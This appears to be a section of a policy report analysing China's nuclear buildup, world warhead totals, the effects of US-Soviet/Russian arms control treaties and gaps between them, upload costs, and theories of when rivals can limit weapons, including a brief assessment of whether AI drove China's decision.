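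Outside scholars anticipated this pressure years before anyone photographed the new silos. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned that threats to China's ability to retaliate might push it to expand its forces or adopt a riskier posture, such as launching on warning. China has since expanded its forces and seems to be moving towards a riskier posture. The warning covered several possible responses, so it was not a precise prediction, but Cunningham and Fravel did not invent the explanation after the fact.

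Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Trøan made this argument in *International Security* in 2023, calling the problem an entangled security dilemma. In a security dilemma, one country's attempt to protect itself makes another feel less safe, so the other arms in response. This one is entangled because conventional and nuclear weapons contribute to the same fears. Chinese strategists worry that accurate American conventional missiles could destroy China's nuclear missiles. They also worry that the United States will be more willing to use a small nuclear weapon in a war over Taiwan as its conventional advantage shrinks. By this argument, an agreement that covered only nuclear weapons would not address much of China's motive for its buildup.

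China creates some of the entanglement itself, because its DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. An American commander trying to destroy conventionally armed launchers before they fired at ships or bases might hit nuclear-armed ones by mistake, and Beijing could take this for the start of an attack on its nuclear force.

### Status and political leverage

Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment accepts that China worries about missile defences but thinks the buildup's main aim is political. In a 2021 article that Bugos quotes, he described it as an attempt to make Washington accept "mutual vulnerability", in which neither country could threaten nuclear war without risking its own destruction. According to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, he has since argued that Chinese leaders thought their apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness and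 wanted to undermine American confidence more generally.

China's recent displays of its weapons fit this explanation. It fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, for the first time since 1980, and paraded several new nuclear weapons through Beijing a year later. In July 2026 it fired a submarine-launched missile more than 7,200 km into the Pacific. But these events do not rule out the survivability explanation, because missiles need testing and a force can deter only if an opponent knows about it.

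The two explanations differ more on when China would stop. If Chinese leaders want a force that can survive an attack, they could stop once they had one, and American restraint on missile defence would let them stop sooner. Zhang expects the size of the buildup to depend heavily on the defences and counterforce weapons that Washington builds. If the leaders want respect, no number of warheads is clearly enough, and they might keep building whatever the United States did about its interceptors. Golden Dome makes this difference impossible to test for now, because both explanations predict that China will respond to it with more weapons.

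Zhao also warns against assuming that China has a finished plan. He has noted that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know their own government's nuclear strategy. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) argues that misperceptions, more than deliberate strategy, increasingly drive the nuclear relationship between China and the United States.

### Parity or coercion

Many American officials suspect more aggressive aims. General John Hyten, then the second-highest officer in the American military, said in 2021 that China was developing more than a minimum deterrent required. The Pentagon wrote that year that China wanted its growing military capabilities partly to coerce Taiwan and to keep other countries out of a war near its borders. In its December 2024 report, the Pentagon added that China seemed to want the ability to inflict far more damage in a nuclear exchange than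 its older, limited retaliation would have.

China's apparent pursuit of low-yield warheads is the most troubling evidence for this view. The Pentagon says China is probably seeking nuclear weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, less than the Hiroshima bomb. It also says the DF-26 and a missile carried by the H-6N bomber are accurate enough to deliver them. A country that wanted only to retaliate against cities would have little use for such weapons. They make more sense for fighting a limited nuclear war, or for deterring an opponent who might start one. The Pentagon has not reported that China has deployed any, and historical tests Zhang has described suggest only that it could build them.

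The evidence for parity depends on what one counts. China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles (475) than the United States (400) or Russia (324). But the United States has about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile and Russia has about 4,400, so China would be far behind both even with 1,000. China could more realistically match the roughly 1,700 strategic warheads that the United States deploys. It would come close if it had 1,500 warheads in 2035 and kept them all ready for use. To do that, China would have to greatly expand its stockpile and stop storing most of its warheads separately from their launchers.

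Whether China intends the buildup for coercion is harder to judge, because a force that can survive an attack is useful both for resisting threats and for making them. Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* describes the buildup as an attempt to avoid American coercion, especially over Taiwan, and as consistent with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Beijing might regard ending the American threat to escalate as defensive, but Taipei would not, because China may then feel freer to use conventional force against Taiwan.

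The best-supported explanation for why China began the buildup is that it wanted its nuclear force to be able to survive a first strike. This explains both the long period of restraint and the change once the United States became China's main adversary, and scholars had described the pressure to protect the force before the silos appeared. It doesn't explain as well why China seems interested in low-yield weapons, or why it would need 1,000 warheads when fewer on submarines and mobile launchers might be enough. Political ambition may well have influenced the size of the force. The evidence that China wants full parity is weak, though American planners have good reason to prepare for the possibility.

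### Why China refuses limits

Beijing maintains that its policy has not changed. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control repeated that China would never use nuclear weapons first and that it kept its forces at the minimum level its security required. Beijing also denied ever engaging in an arms race. CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?* traces the phrase "minimum level" to China's defence white papers of 2015 and 2019. The arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 while the wording stayed the same, so "minimum" evidently means whatever Chinese leaders think the threat requires, and foreign governments cannot use the phrase to predict how many warheads China will build.

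China argues that the United States and Russia should cut first, a position it repeated in February 2026. The two countries still hold about 83 per cent of the world's stockpiled warheads. An equal limit would mean either a much larger Chinese arsenal or very large American and Russian cuts, while a limit at present levels would make China's numerical inferiority permanent. China also has reason to refuse a limit because inspections would reveal information that helps an attacker more against a small force than against a large one.

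This argument was stronger when China had 290 warheads and was adding few. It is also a poor reason to reject measures that don't limit weapons. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that Beijing had no interest in broader arms control discussions, including talks on notifying the United States before missile launches. Such notices would not cap China's arsenal or reveal its size, and China has exchanged them with Russia since 2009.

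China has not always refused to talk. It rejected three-way talks during President Trump's first term and initially rebuffed President Biden, but Biden and Xi agreed in November 2021 to look into discussions on strategic stability. In 2024, China suspended nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Russia had already linked inspections to the war in Ukraine in a similar way. At Shenzhen in November 2026, China joined in promising a dialogue on nuclear risks. Before that meeting, the White House said Trump would push for reductions, but one of his officials said no deal was expected.

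The United States responds that China cannot claim special treatment for having a small arsenal while enlarging it faster than anyone else and declining to explain why. In his Geneva speech in February 2026, Thomas DiNanno of the State Department also accused China of secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled its tests to hide them. A country can muffle a test by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity, which weakens the shock that reaches distant seismometers.

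China denied the accusation. Robert Floyd, who heads the international organisation that monitors nuclear testing, said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time. But the network can reliably detect only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so a smaller or muffled test could have gone undetected. The public evidence is too limited to establish whether a test took place.

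Even if the accusation is true, secret tests would explain little about the number of Chinese warheads. Zhang says the buildup uses designs that China completed before it stopped testing in 1996. Small secret tests would be more useful for developing new low-yield warheads. China has been expanding its test site at Lop Nur and its factories for warhead components, which Korda says could mean better warheads, more of them, or both. Secret tests would matter more because they would damage trust, since the informal halt in testing is one of the few nuclear restraints that China, Russia and the United States all still claim to observe.

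### What the date of the decision implies about AI

If Zhang's date of 2015–16 is right, AI is unlikely to have caused the buildup. The breakthrough in deep learning had already happened, but military plans for AI came only around 2017. American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons already gave Chinese planners enough reason to worry.

The satellite images show that China started building the desert silos in about 2020, so a decision as late as 2018 or 2019 would also fit. The earlier date depends on Zhang's reading of Chinese sources, and Beijing has never published the decision.

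AI could still have affected China's later choices, such as how quickly to prepare for launch on warning or how many silos to fill. Fear that AI would help the United States find mobile missiles would have given China another reason to build more. But in 2021 the Pentagon described China's plans for military AI mainly as preparation for a conventional war over Taiwan. Kristensen and Korda assume that nuclear command systems, in China as elsewhere, still use AI mainly for support work such as maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring.

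## Warhead counts with and without treaties

The number of nuclear weapons in the world is still falling despite China's expansion. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and had fallen 83 per cent, to 12,187, by the beginning of 2026. Officials often credit arms control agreements for the decline. If they are right, the end of the treaties is a serious loss, but if Washington and Moscow would have made most of the cuts anyway, replacing New START matters less.

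### The world total

The total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement as well as the stockpile. The United States and Russia own about 86 per cent of it.

| Country | Stockpile | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | – | 620 |
| France | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | – | 225 |
| India | 190 | – | 190 |
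| Pakistan | 170 | – | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | – | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

The American figure is the most reliable, because the United States published the size of its stockpile up to September 2023. The Russian figure is an outside estimate. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, which is 200 more than in the table.

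The total barely fell in 2025. It had been 12,241 a year earlier, according to the SIPRI figures in PIR Center's *Additional Infographics for Chapter 2*. The number of retired warheads fell by 185 while stockpiles grew by 131, but part of each change reflects how warheads were counted. Russia accounts for 91 of the 131, and Kristensen and Korda attribute that increase partly to new information rather than new weapons. The 2026 total also includes up to 80 old French warheads that the previous year's table left out, although France had probably removed the last of them from its submarines by late 2023.

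SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (June 2026) warned that the decline was "likely to be reversed in the coming years". Some journalists reported that this had already happened. For instance, Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026) described global inventories as increasing again, which is true of stockpiles but not of the total.

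The total will start to rise when countries add warheads faster than the United States and Russia dismantle old ones. Dismantlement has slowed a great deal. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds and dismantles American warheads, took apart 11,683 between 1994 and 2020, or about 430 a year, according to its *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021). In 2023 it dismantled 69, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*. Because the total includes retired warheads waiting to be dismantled, the stockpile is a better guide to the danger.

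### Cuts that no treaty required

The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, five years before the first treaty. It had fallen to 22,217 when the Berlin Wall fell in late 1989, according to NNSA's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency* (2024). No treaty had required the United States to give up any of those roughly 9,000 warheads, since even the INF Treaty let both sides keep the warheads from the missiles they destroyed. Yet the world total kept rising until 1986, so the Soviet Union must have added far more than the United States removed. SALT I did little to prevent this because it froze the number of launchers but let a country replace a single-warhead missile with one carrying several.

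The fastest cuts came at the end of the Cold War, and many were to shorter-range weapons that no treaty limited. On 27 September 1991 President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. He challenged the Soviet Union to make similar cuts. Mikhail Gorbachev announced Soviet cuts eight days later, and Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced more in January 1992. The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) describes this as the largest reduction the country has made in so short a time.

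The START negotiators needed nine years to agree on a text. A small group of officials drew up Bush's plan, and Bush telephoned Gorbachev, Yeltsin and the main European leaders so late that, as Koch notes, they had no time for detailed consultation.

Moscow had an unusual reason to agree. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* explains that Soviet officials feared losing control of tactical weapons in the Caucasus and Central Asia as the country broke up. Officials in Washington feared much the same thing. Both governments therefore wanted to return these weapons to secure storage more than they wanted to bargain over them, a situation that is unlikely to recur.

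The initiatives show that two rivals can make very large cuts without a treaty. Each government was responding to the other, and reciprocal restraint is a form of arms control, so the cuts are not evidence that arms control was unnecessary. The initiatives did not include verification, and American officials accuse Russia of breaking its 1991–92 promises. In 2020 outside analysts estimated that Russia had about 1,800 shorter-range warheads and the United States about 230. Still, the informal restraint has not collapsed. US Strategic Command predicted in 2020 that Russia would add many more of these weapons, but as of March 2026 the State Department had seen no sign of a large increase.

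Treaties also helped manage the Soviet collapse. In a 1992 protocol to START I, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed to give up the Soviet strategic weapons on their territory.

Between 1967 and 2023 the American stockpile shrank by about 27,500 warheads. Roughly a third of that reduction came before the Berlin Wall fell, another 40 per cent between 1990 and 1994, and only about a quarter after START I took effect in December 1994. Kristensen and colleagues argue that the vast majority of the global reduction happened in the 1990s, not under recent agreements. This is a good reason not to credit New START with the reduction, but a weaker argument against treaties in general, because Washington and Moscow signed START I in 1991 and carried it out during the same decade.

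### Gaps in treaty coverage

When New START expired, the Federation of American Scientists made the common but mistaken claim that strategic weapons had no treaty-bound cap for the first time since 1972. Just Security's *The End of Treaty Nostalgia*, by a supporter of New START, points out that long stretches of the Cold War passed without a strategic treaty in force. Those periods offer a rough test of what happens when legal limits disappear.

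SALT I lapsed in October 1977, but both governments went on observing it while they negotiated SALT II. They then largely observed SALT II until 1986, although it never took effect. For almost nine years, they largely kept to limits that did not legally bind them. This may have required little restraint, since the limits allowed each side more than 2,000 missile launchers and bombers, and the number of warheads in the world was still climbing towards its peak.

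President Reagan abandoned the SALT II limits in 1986, and START I did not take effect until December 1994. In the eight and a half years between, the world total of warheads began to fall and the American stockpile halved. The Cold War was also ending, however, and a government that expects its rival to become a partner has little reason to race. These years show that a cap is not always needed to prevent an arms race, but they do not show that caps are useless between hostile governments.

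The shortest gap ran from the expiry of START I in December 2009 to the start of New START in February 2011. It was mainly a gap in verification, because START I inspections had ended but the Moscow Treaty was still in force. The Moscow Treaty's limits were not due until the end of 2012, and New START replaced it before then with limits that were not due until February 2018. So for more than eight years after START I expired, neither country had to keep its strategic warheads below a set number. Neither built up its arsenal in that time, though both had a deadline to prepare for.

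The last years of New START were a partial gap too, because Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges but promised to keep to the limits. SIPRI's estimate of Russia's deployed warheads rose from 1,588 in 2022 to 1,796 in January 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch*. About 1,596 of these are on missiles rather than at bomber bases, 46 over the old limit. Analysts estimate such figures by multiplying the number of launchers by an assumed number of warheads on each, so an excess of 3 per cent is well within their margin of error. Most of the latest rise also reflects a reassessment. At most, the figures are consistent with the State Department's suspicion that Russia slightly exceeded the limit at times in 2024.

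In 1977, 1986 and 2009, American and Soviet or Russian diplomats were already negotiating the next treaty, which gave both governments a reason to show restraint. They have not been negotiating one since February 2026. The present gap is therefore a much harder test of restraint without a treaty than the earlier ones were, but it has lasted less than a year.

### How many warheads each side could add

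The quickest way for a country to expand its deployed arsenal is to load stored warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists estimated how many warheads each country could add this way.

| Force | United States | Russia | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | About 400 more | About 400 more | Money, staff and time, all of which delayed modernisation programmes already need |
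| Submarines | 400 to 500 more in practice; 800 to 900 in theory | 200 to 300 more | Submarines must return to port in turn; full loads make small strikes harder |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available | Hundreds | Loaded aircraft are more exposed to accidents and terrorism |

The United States has 400 land-based missiles with one warhead each. About half of them could carry three, which would add about 400 warheads. The Air Force could also put missiles back into 50 empty silos, which would probably take several years. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable* reports that some missiles would first need a new payload bus, the part that carries several warheads and releases them at different targets. In March 2026 the Air Force test-launched an unarmed missile with two re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads on the way down, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons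 Center. The test shows that the Air Force is keeping open the option of adding warheads, but not that it has decided to add them.

The weight of extra warheads also shortens a missile's range. *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (Congressional Budget Office, 2020) explains that heavily loaded submarines might have to patrol closer to their targets, as they did in the Cold War, and spend more time getting there and back. Putting several warheads on each silo-based missile has a more serious drawback, because it gives both sides a stronger incentive to fire first.

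Each missile on American submarines carries four or five warheads and has room for eight. Filling every missile would leave commanders unable to fire one with only one or two warheads, so the Federation of American Scientists thinks the Navy would use only about half of the remaining space.

Crews could load nuclear weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, since hundreds are already stored at the bomber bases. Restoring the 30 B-52s that the Air Force converted to conventional use would take longer. The conversion removed a switch and a connection box needed to arm nuclear weapons, and Russia complained in 2018 that the changes looked easy to reverse. A former B-52 pilot agreed, but a senior Democrat in Congress expected the work to be expensive.

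The Federation of American Scientists calculates that the United States and Russia could nearly double their deployed forces by loading stored warheads onto missiles, though it considers a maximum upload highly unlikely. Moving warheads out of storage would not change the world total, so a serious arms race could begin while that total was still falling.

It is unclear how much military difference adding warheads to existing missiles would make. The Congressional Budget Office cites a Pentagon assessment, made soon after New START took effect, that no plausible Russian expansion would bring a significant military advantage, mainly because the United States always has some missile submarines at sea. RAND's *New START's Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026) argues that an immediate arms race is unlikely because both governments are more confident that they could retaliate than they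 were in the Cold War. It adds that Russia may still add warheads this way, since doing so is faster and cheaper than building new missiles.

### What expansion would cost

In 2020 the Congressional Budget Office estimated what it would cost the Pentagon to return to the levels in three earlier treaties. One approach was to put more warheads on each missile and bomber, buying more missiles and bombers only where necessary. The other was to keep today's light warhead loads and buy many more missiles, submarines and bombers.

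| Target level | Heavier loads | More missiles, submarines and bombers |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow Treaty: 1,700 to 2,200 warheads | No extra cost | No extra cost |
| START II: 3,000 to 3,500 | $100 million once | $114–172 billion once, then $3–8 billion a year |
| START I: 6,000 | $88–149 billion once, then $4–10 billion a year | $410–439 billion once, then $24–28 billion a year |

For comparison, the Pentagon was already planning to spend $240 billion producing the next generation of these weapons. The estimates are in 2020 dollars and leave out the cost of making warheads, which the Congressional Budget Office put very roughly at $15 million to $20 million each. If the United States needed 3,000 new warheads to reach 6,000, that would add $45 billion to $60 billion. Submarines, missiles and bombers beyond those already planned would probably not arrive before the late 2030s.

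The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) put the ten-year cost of operating and modernising American nuclear forces at $946 billion, up 25 per cent from its estimate two years earlier. That figure leaves out an 81 per cent cost overrun on the Sentinel, the next American land-based missile, as Landay reported for Reuters. Russia has also had trouble with its new Sarmat missile, which is more than eight years late and has failed most of its flight tests.

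The money a treaty saves depends on what its members would have built without it. The cost of a moderate American upload is low enough that it would hardly deter anyone, so a legal limit could make a difference. A return to 6,000 warheads would be slow and extremely expensive, and the limits of budgets and factories would discourage it even without a treaty.

### Did the treaties restrain anyone?

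People who believe the treaties held back an arms race can point to the steps the United States took to comply with New START. It closed submarine launch tubes, emptied 50 silos and converted 30 bombers, which helped bring its deployed missiles and bombers down from about 880 to the permitted 700. The Navy probably would not have disabled working tubes if the treaty had merely recorded its own plans.

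Arguments from some of the treaty's opponents support the same conclusion. NIPP argued in February 2026 that another extension would have weakened American deterrence and made a Chinese war against Taiwan more likely. That argument makes sense only if the limits were keeping the United States below the number of warheads it needed. President Biden's senior arms control adviser, Pranay Vaddi, had also said in 2024 that the country might need to deploy more within a few years.

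The opposing view is that governments sign limits once they are ready to accept them. Just Security's article argues that the big cuts of the late Cold War came from a change in politics and that treaties "follow geopolitics". Compliance with unratified treaties supports this view. Neither SALT II nor START II took effect, yet the Congressional Budget Office notes that both sides largely complied with both treaties. Compliance with START II was closer on warhead totals than on the ban on land-based missiles with several warheads, since Russia kept its SS-18s.

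Warhead counts alone cannot show whether treaties reduced arsenals. If governments sign treaties when they already want fewer weapons, the counts will fall afterward even if the treaties had no effect. Measuring a treaty's effect requires estimating how many warheads each country would have deployed without it, and that estimate has to come from military plans and budgets, many of which are secret.

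The treaties' limits are also misleading to compare, because the counting rules changed. The limit fell from 6,000 warheads in START I to 1,550 in New START, a cut of 74 per cent. But the American force that counted as 1,467 warheads under New START's rules in 2020 would have counted as 1,962 under the Moscow Treaty's, 2,760 under START II's and 3,920 under START I's. By START I's rules, the United States was only 35 per cent below the old limit. Those rules reflect how many warheads the missiles could carry more than how many they did carry, and much room remains to load more.

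Warhead counts also leave out much of what the treaties were meant to achieve. A world total does not show whether the warheads are concentrated on a few vulnerable missiles, what inspectors learned, or whether commanders based their plans on the enemy's actual forces or on an overestimate of them.

The treaties probably deserve a small share of the credit for the fall from 70,300 warheads and a larger share for limiting how many strategic warheads were deployed. The upload estimates suggest that without New START, the United States could fairly soon have put another 800 to 900 warheads on its missiles and Russia another 600 to 700, although they might not have wanted to. Restraint of that size is worthwhile but small compared with the cuts of the early 1990s.

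Future counts will be less reliable than these. Until 2023, analysts could check their estimates of American and Russian deployed forces against the two governments' New START declarations. Britain stopped publishing its numbers in 2021 and France in 2026.

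## Theories of when rivals can limit their weapons

Warhead counts don't show whether treaties restrain governments or only record what they had already decided. Theories of arms control give competing answers, and each has implications for when we should expect treaties to end. If theories that leave out AI can explain why the treaties ended, the treaties could have ended without AI.

### Shared interests and Gray's paradox

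In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Halperin argued that enemies share interests even in their military forces, where they seem most opposed. They wrote that the two superpowers were "to some extent trapped by our military technology", a line Gavin (2026) quotes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*. If the weapons could cause a war that neither side wants, both sides gain by changing them, however much they dislike each other.

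This shared interest can survive great hostility. Jervis points out that even in the Second World War the two sides refrained from using poison gas. But avoiding war is rarely a government's only aim. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Schelling urged President Kennedy to plan nuclear strikes meant to frighten Soviet leaders rather than to destroy targets. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later pointed out that if the United States used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until somebody decided to strike first with everything. Gavin concludes that Schelling wanted both to reduce the risk of nuclear war and to exploit it, and that American policy did the same. A government that uses the risk of war to protect its allies has a reason to resist measures that would remove that risk.

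The strategist Colin Gray was much more pessimistic. In *House of Cards* (1992) he described what he called the arms control paradox. In the catalogue LibraryCat's summary, the more motivated countries are to fight each other, the less interested they are in arms control. Gray also said that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily agree on limits with Britain or France, but it has no need for such limits. Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, applies the argument to the present in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025). He thinks Russia and China want to overturn the international order, so they have no interest in a "stability" that would preserve it.

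The timing of arms control agreements gives Gray some support. The deepest cuts came as the Cold War was ending, and Jervis thought that changes inside the Soviet Union had done more for arms control than new technology or clever negotiators. The 1972 agreements are harder for Gray to explain, because Washington and Moscow signed them while backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War. His supporters can reply that those agreements achieved little. Trachtenberg notes that the Soviet Union's largest build-up of counterforce weapons came after the ABM Treaty. That is a fair criticism of American hopes for the treaty, but the build-up might have been even larger if Soviet planners had also faced a nationwide American defence.

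Gray may also have the causation partly backwards. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* argues that restraint can cause better political relations as well as result from them. The INF Treaty is a plausible example, since Reagan and Gorbachev signed it two years before the Berlin Wall fell. However, Gorbachev's reforms were already under way, so it is hard to say how much the treaty contributed.

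A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which also draws on Gray, adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect negotiations. Washington's delay in accusing Russia over the 9M729 missile may be an example, though officials said they had not understood the early tests.

### Treaties as a form of competition

Gray assumed that rivalry prevents useful treaties, but others think it is often the reason for signing them. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the historian John Maurer gives the example of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed the United States ten tons of battleship for every six of Japan's. In return, the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan stronger close to home. The two sides could agree to unequal limits because each got an advantage it valued.

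Maurer finds the same motive behind the ABM Treaty. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American computers and electronics would eventually produce far better missile defences than the Soviet Union could build. They wanted 12 sites, but the first phase survived a tied Senate vote in August 1969 only because the vice president voted for it. Since Congress would not pay for a large system, Laird and Packard backed a treaty that would limit the Soviets to a small one. When Congress seemed willing to fund more, they proposed allowing four American sites and one Soviet site. They later proposed allowing thousands of interceptors at American missile silos, with the Soviets still confined to Moscow. President Nixon thought the Soviets would accept only equal limits.

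Officials who hoped to eventually build a larger system won the right to keep researching and testing defences, as well as a clause that allowed withdrawal. Supporters of strategic stability saw the treaty as a permanent ban on a dangerous technology, while Laird's side saw it as a way to delay the Soviets until American technology and politics were ready. By the late 1990s, many on that side thought they were. President Bush was not necessarily carrying out a thirty-year-old plan, but this split helps explain why the treaty lasted as long as it did, and why it lost so much of its American support even though Russia was not breaking it.

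Green's *The Revolution that Failed* uses American records from 1969 to 1979 to argue that the United States did not act as the theory of mutually assured destruction would predict. According to the theory, once both sides can retaliate after any attack, extra weapons are useless and limits should be easy to negotiate. Yet during the SALT talks the United States built weapons to destroy Soviet missiles and planned for a long nuclear war. The talks produced little beyond high limits on weapons, and Green considers Cold War arms control to have been very popular but without substance.

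In *Book Review Roundtable*, which Mahnken introduces, the political scientist Scott Sagan describes Green's argument that American leaders feared a democracy would lose a race in numbers against the Soviet command economy. They therefore sought limits on numbers but left themselves free to improve their missiles, where they were ahead. Sagan finds this convincing but thinks Green underestimates the military. In the 1970s civilian leaders wanted the option of sparing Soviet cities, but the officers who wrote the war plan defined "city" in a way that meant the strikes would have destroyed them anyway. In *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, Perkovich (2021) criticizes Green for attacking a straw man but values his archival research. Neither criticism much weakens the evidence that Washington used the talks to compete.

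If Maurer and Green are right, a treaty lasts as long as each side thinks it is better off with the treaty than without it. A treaty can end without any change in hostility if one side's technology improves or a new rival appears.

### Why inspections can make a deal impossible

Arms control is rare, and the usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out that this explanation is incomplete, because a government could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. They try to explain why governments almost never do this.

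In their model, one country could build a new weapon, and a second could respond by attacking or by building weapons of its own. Both would save the cost by agreeing that the first country will not build. The agreement has to meet two requirements:

1. The chance of catching a violation must be high enough that cheating does not pay. The necessary chance is higher if a cheater could finish the weapon quickly or would gain a lot from it.
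2. The inspections must not reveal so much that the second country would rather use the information than keep the agreement. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

The first requirement sets a minimum level of openness and the second sets a maximum. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If the second country's satellites and spies already provide the minimum, it needs no inspectors, and the second requirement does not matter.

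In a simplified example with invented numbers, the first country gains 30 if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if it is caught. If *p* is the chance of being caught, the country expects no gain from cheating when 20*p* ≥ 30(1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least 60 per cent. The second country's satellites give it only a 40 per cent chance of catching the first, so it needs inspectors.

Now suppose that the agreement is worth 20 to the second country, and that each percentage point of detection above 40 also gives it military information worth 0.5. At 80 per cent, the information is worth 20 (40 × 0.5), as much as the agreement itself. Beyond that point, the second country would do better to attack or start an arms race. Inspections that catch between 60 and 80 per cent of violations therefore suit both countries. Small changes to the assumptions lead to different results:

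| Change to the example | Minimum detection | Maximum safe detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% | Deal with inspectors |
| Inspections reveal three times as much | 60% | 53% | No deal |
| Satellites alone catch 60% of violations | 60% | Not relevant | Deal without inspectors |
| A looser limit cuts the gain from cheating to 10 | 33% | Not relevant | Deal without inspectors |

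The last row shows why a high ceiling is easier to agree on than a ban. A few extra warheads matter much less to a country that already has 1,550 than to one that is supposed to have none. Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Their most striking evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until shortly before the American invasion of 2003. Most of the time, it was blocking access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security service that both hid weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to keep inspectors out even with no weapons to hide. Washington took his refusal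 as a sign of guilt.

Britain had a similar problem in the early 1930s. It opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have shown France how few military supplies Britain had, and so how little its promise of protection was worth. Limits on large warships needed no inspectors, because no country could secretly build a battleship.

The same trade-off became milder during the INF negotiations. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. The final treaty's inspections were much less intrusive. At the missile factory the Americans monitored, a sensor could identify a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of permitted ones.

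Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure does not measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman assume that both sides would prefer a deal if they could check it safely. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that both sides must first want a deal. A government that expects to win an arms race, or wants the weapon for use against a third country, may refuse even a perfectly verified agreement.

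### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

The trade-off also depends on the technology. Political scientists have identified two features that make a weapon harder to control. The first is that its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, which raises the minimum level of detection an agreement needs. The second is that armed forces and businesses use the technology widely. Inspectors looking for one weapon can then learn about many others, and about valuable commercial secrets, which lowers the maximum level of detection that is safe.

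Sorting 24 weapon technologies by these features gives 29 cases, because some technologies changed category over time:

| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian versions** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Governments limited both. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and tanks. Governments limited many, usually without inspectors or with tightly restricted visits. |
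| **Hard to tell from civilian versions** | 6 cases, including nuclear material and chemical weapons. Governments limited three, through narrow bans or intrusive inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and satellites since 1970. The only agreement, the ban on biological weapons, has serious verification problems. |

The talks on anti-satellite weapons are a good test because they overlapped with more successful talks between the same governments. Washington and Moscow signed SALT II in June 1979, but they reached no agreement on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79 or in two later attempts. A spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also approach one to destroy it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans refused. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections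 thorough enough to settle such questions could reveal too much about other American satellites. The comparison is imperfect because negotiators had been working on SALT II for much longer.

The pattern is also less conclusive than it looks in the table. The most difficult category has only five cases, and governments may not have wanted limits on all of them. Several explanations can fit the same success. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded with SALT I in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, but in the same years both countries moved their military missiles into silos, which made them much easier to tell from the rockets used for space exploration.

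Either way, long-range missiles remain among the easiest weapons to control. The resemblance between weapons and civilian technology therefore cannot explain why New START had no successor. It is a more serious obstacle to any limit on Golden Dome, whose armed satellites would fall into the category that is hardest to control.

### The arithmetic of three rivals

All the theories so far concern two countries. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that this was partly deliberate, because the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. That makes their method an awkward starting point for a deal with one of the countries it was partly meant to contain.

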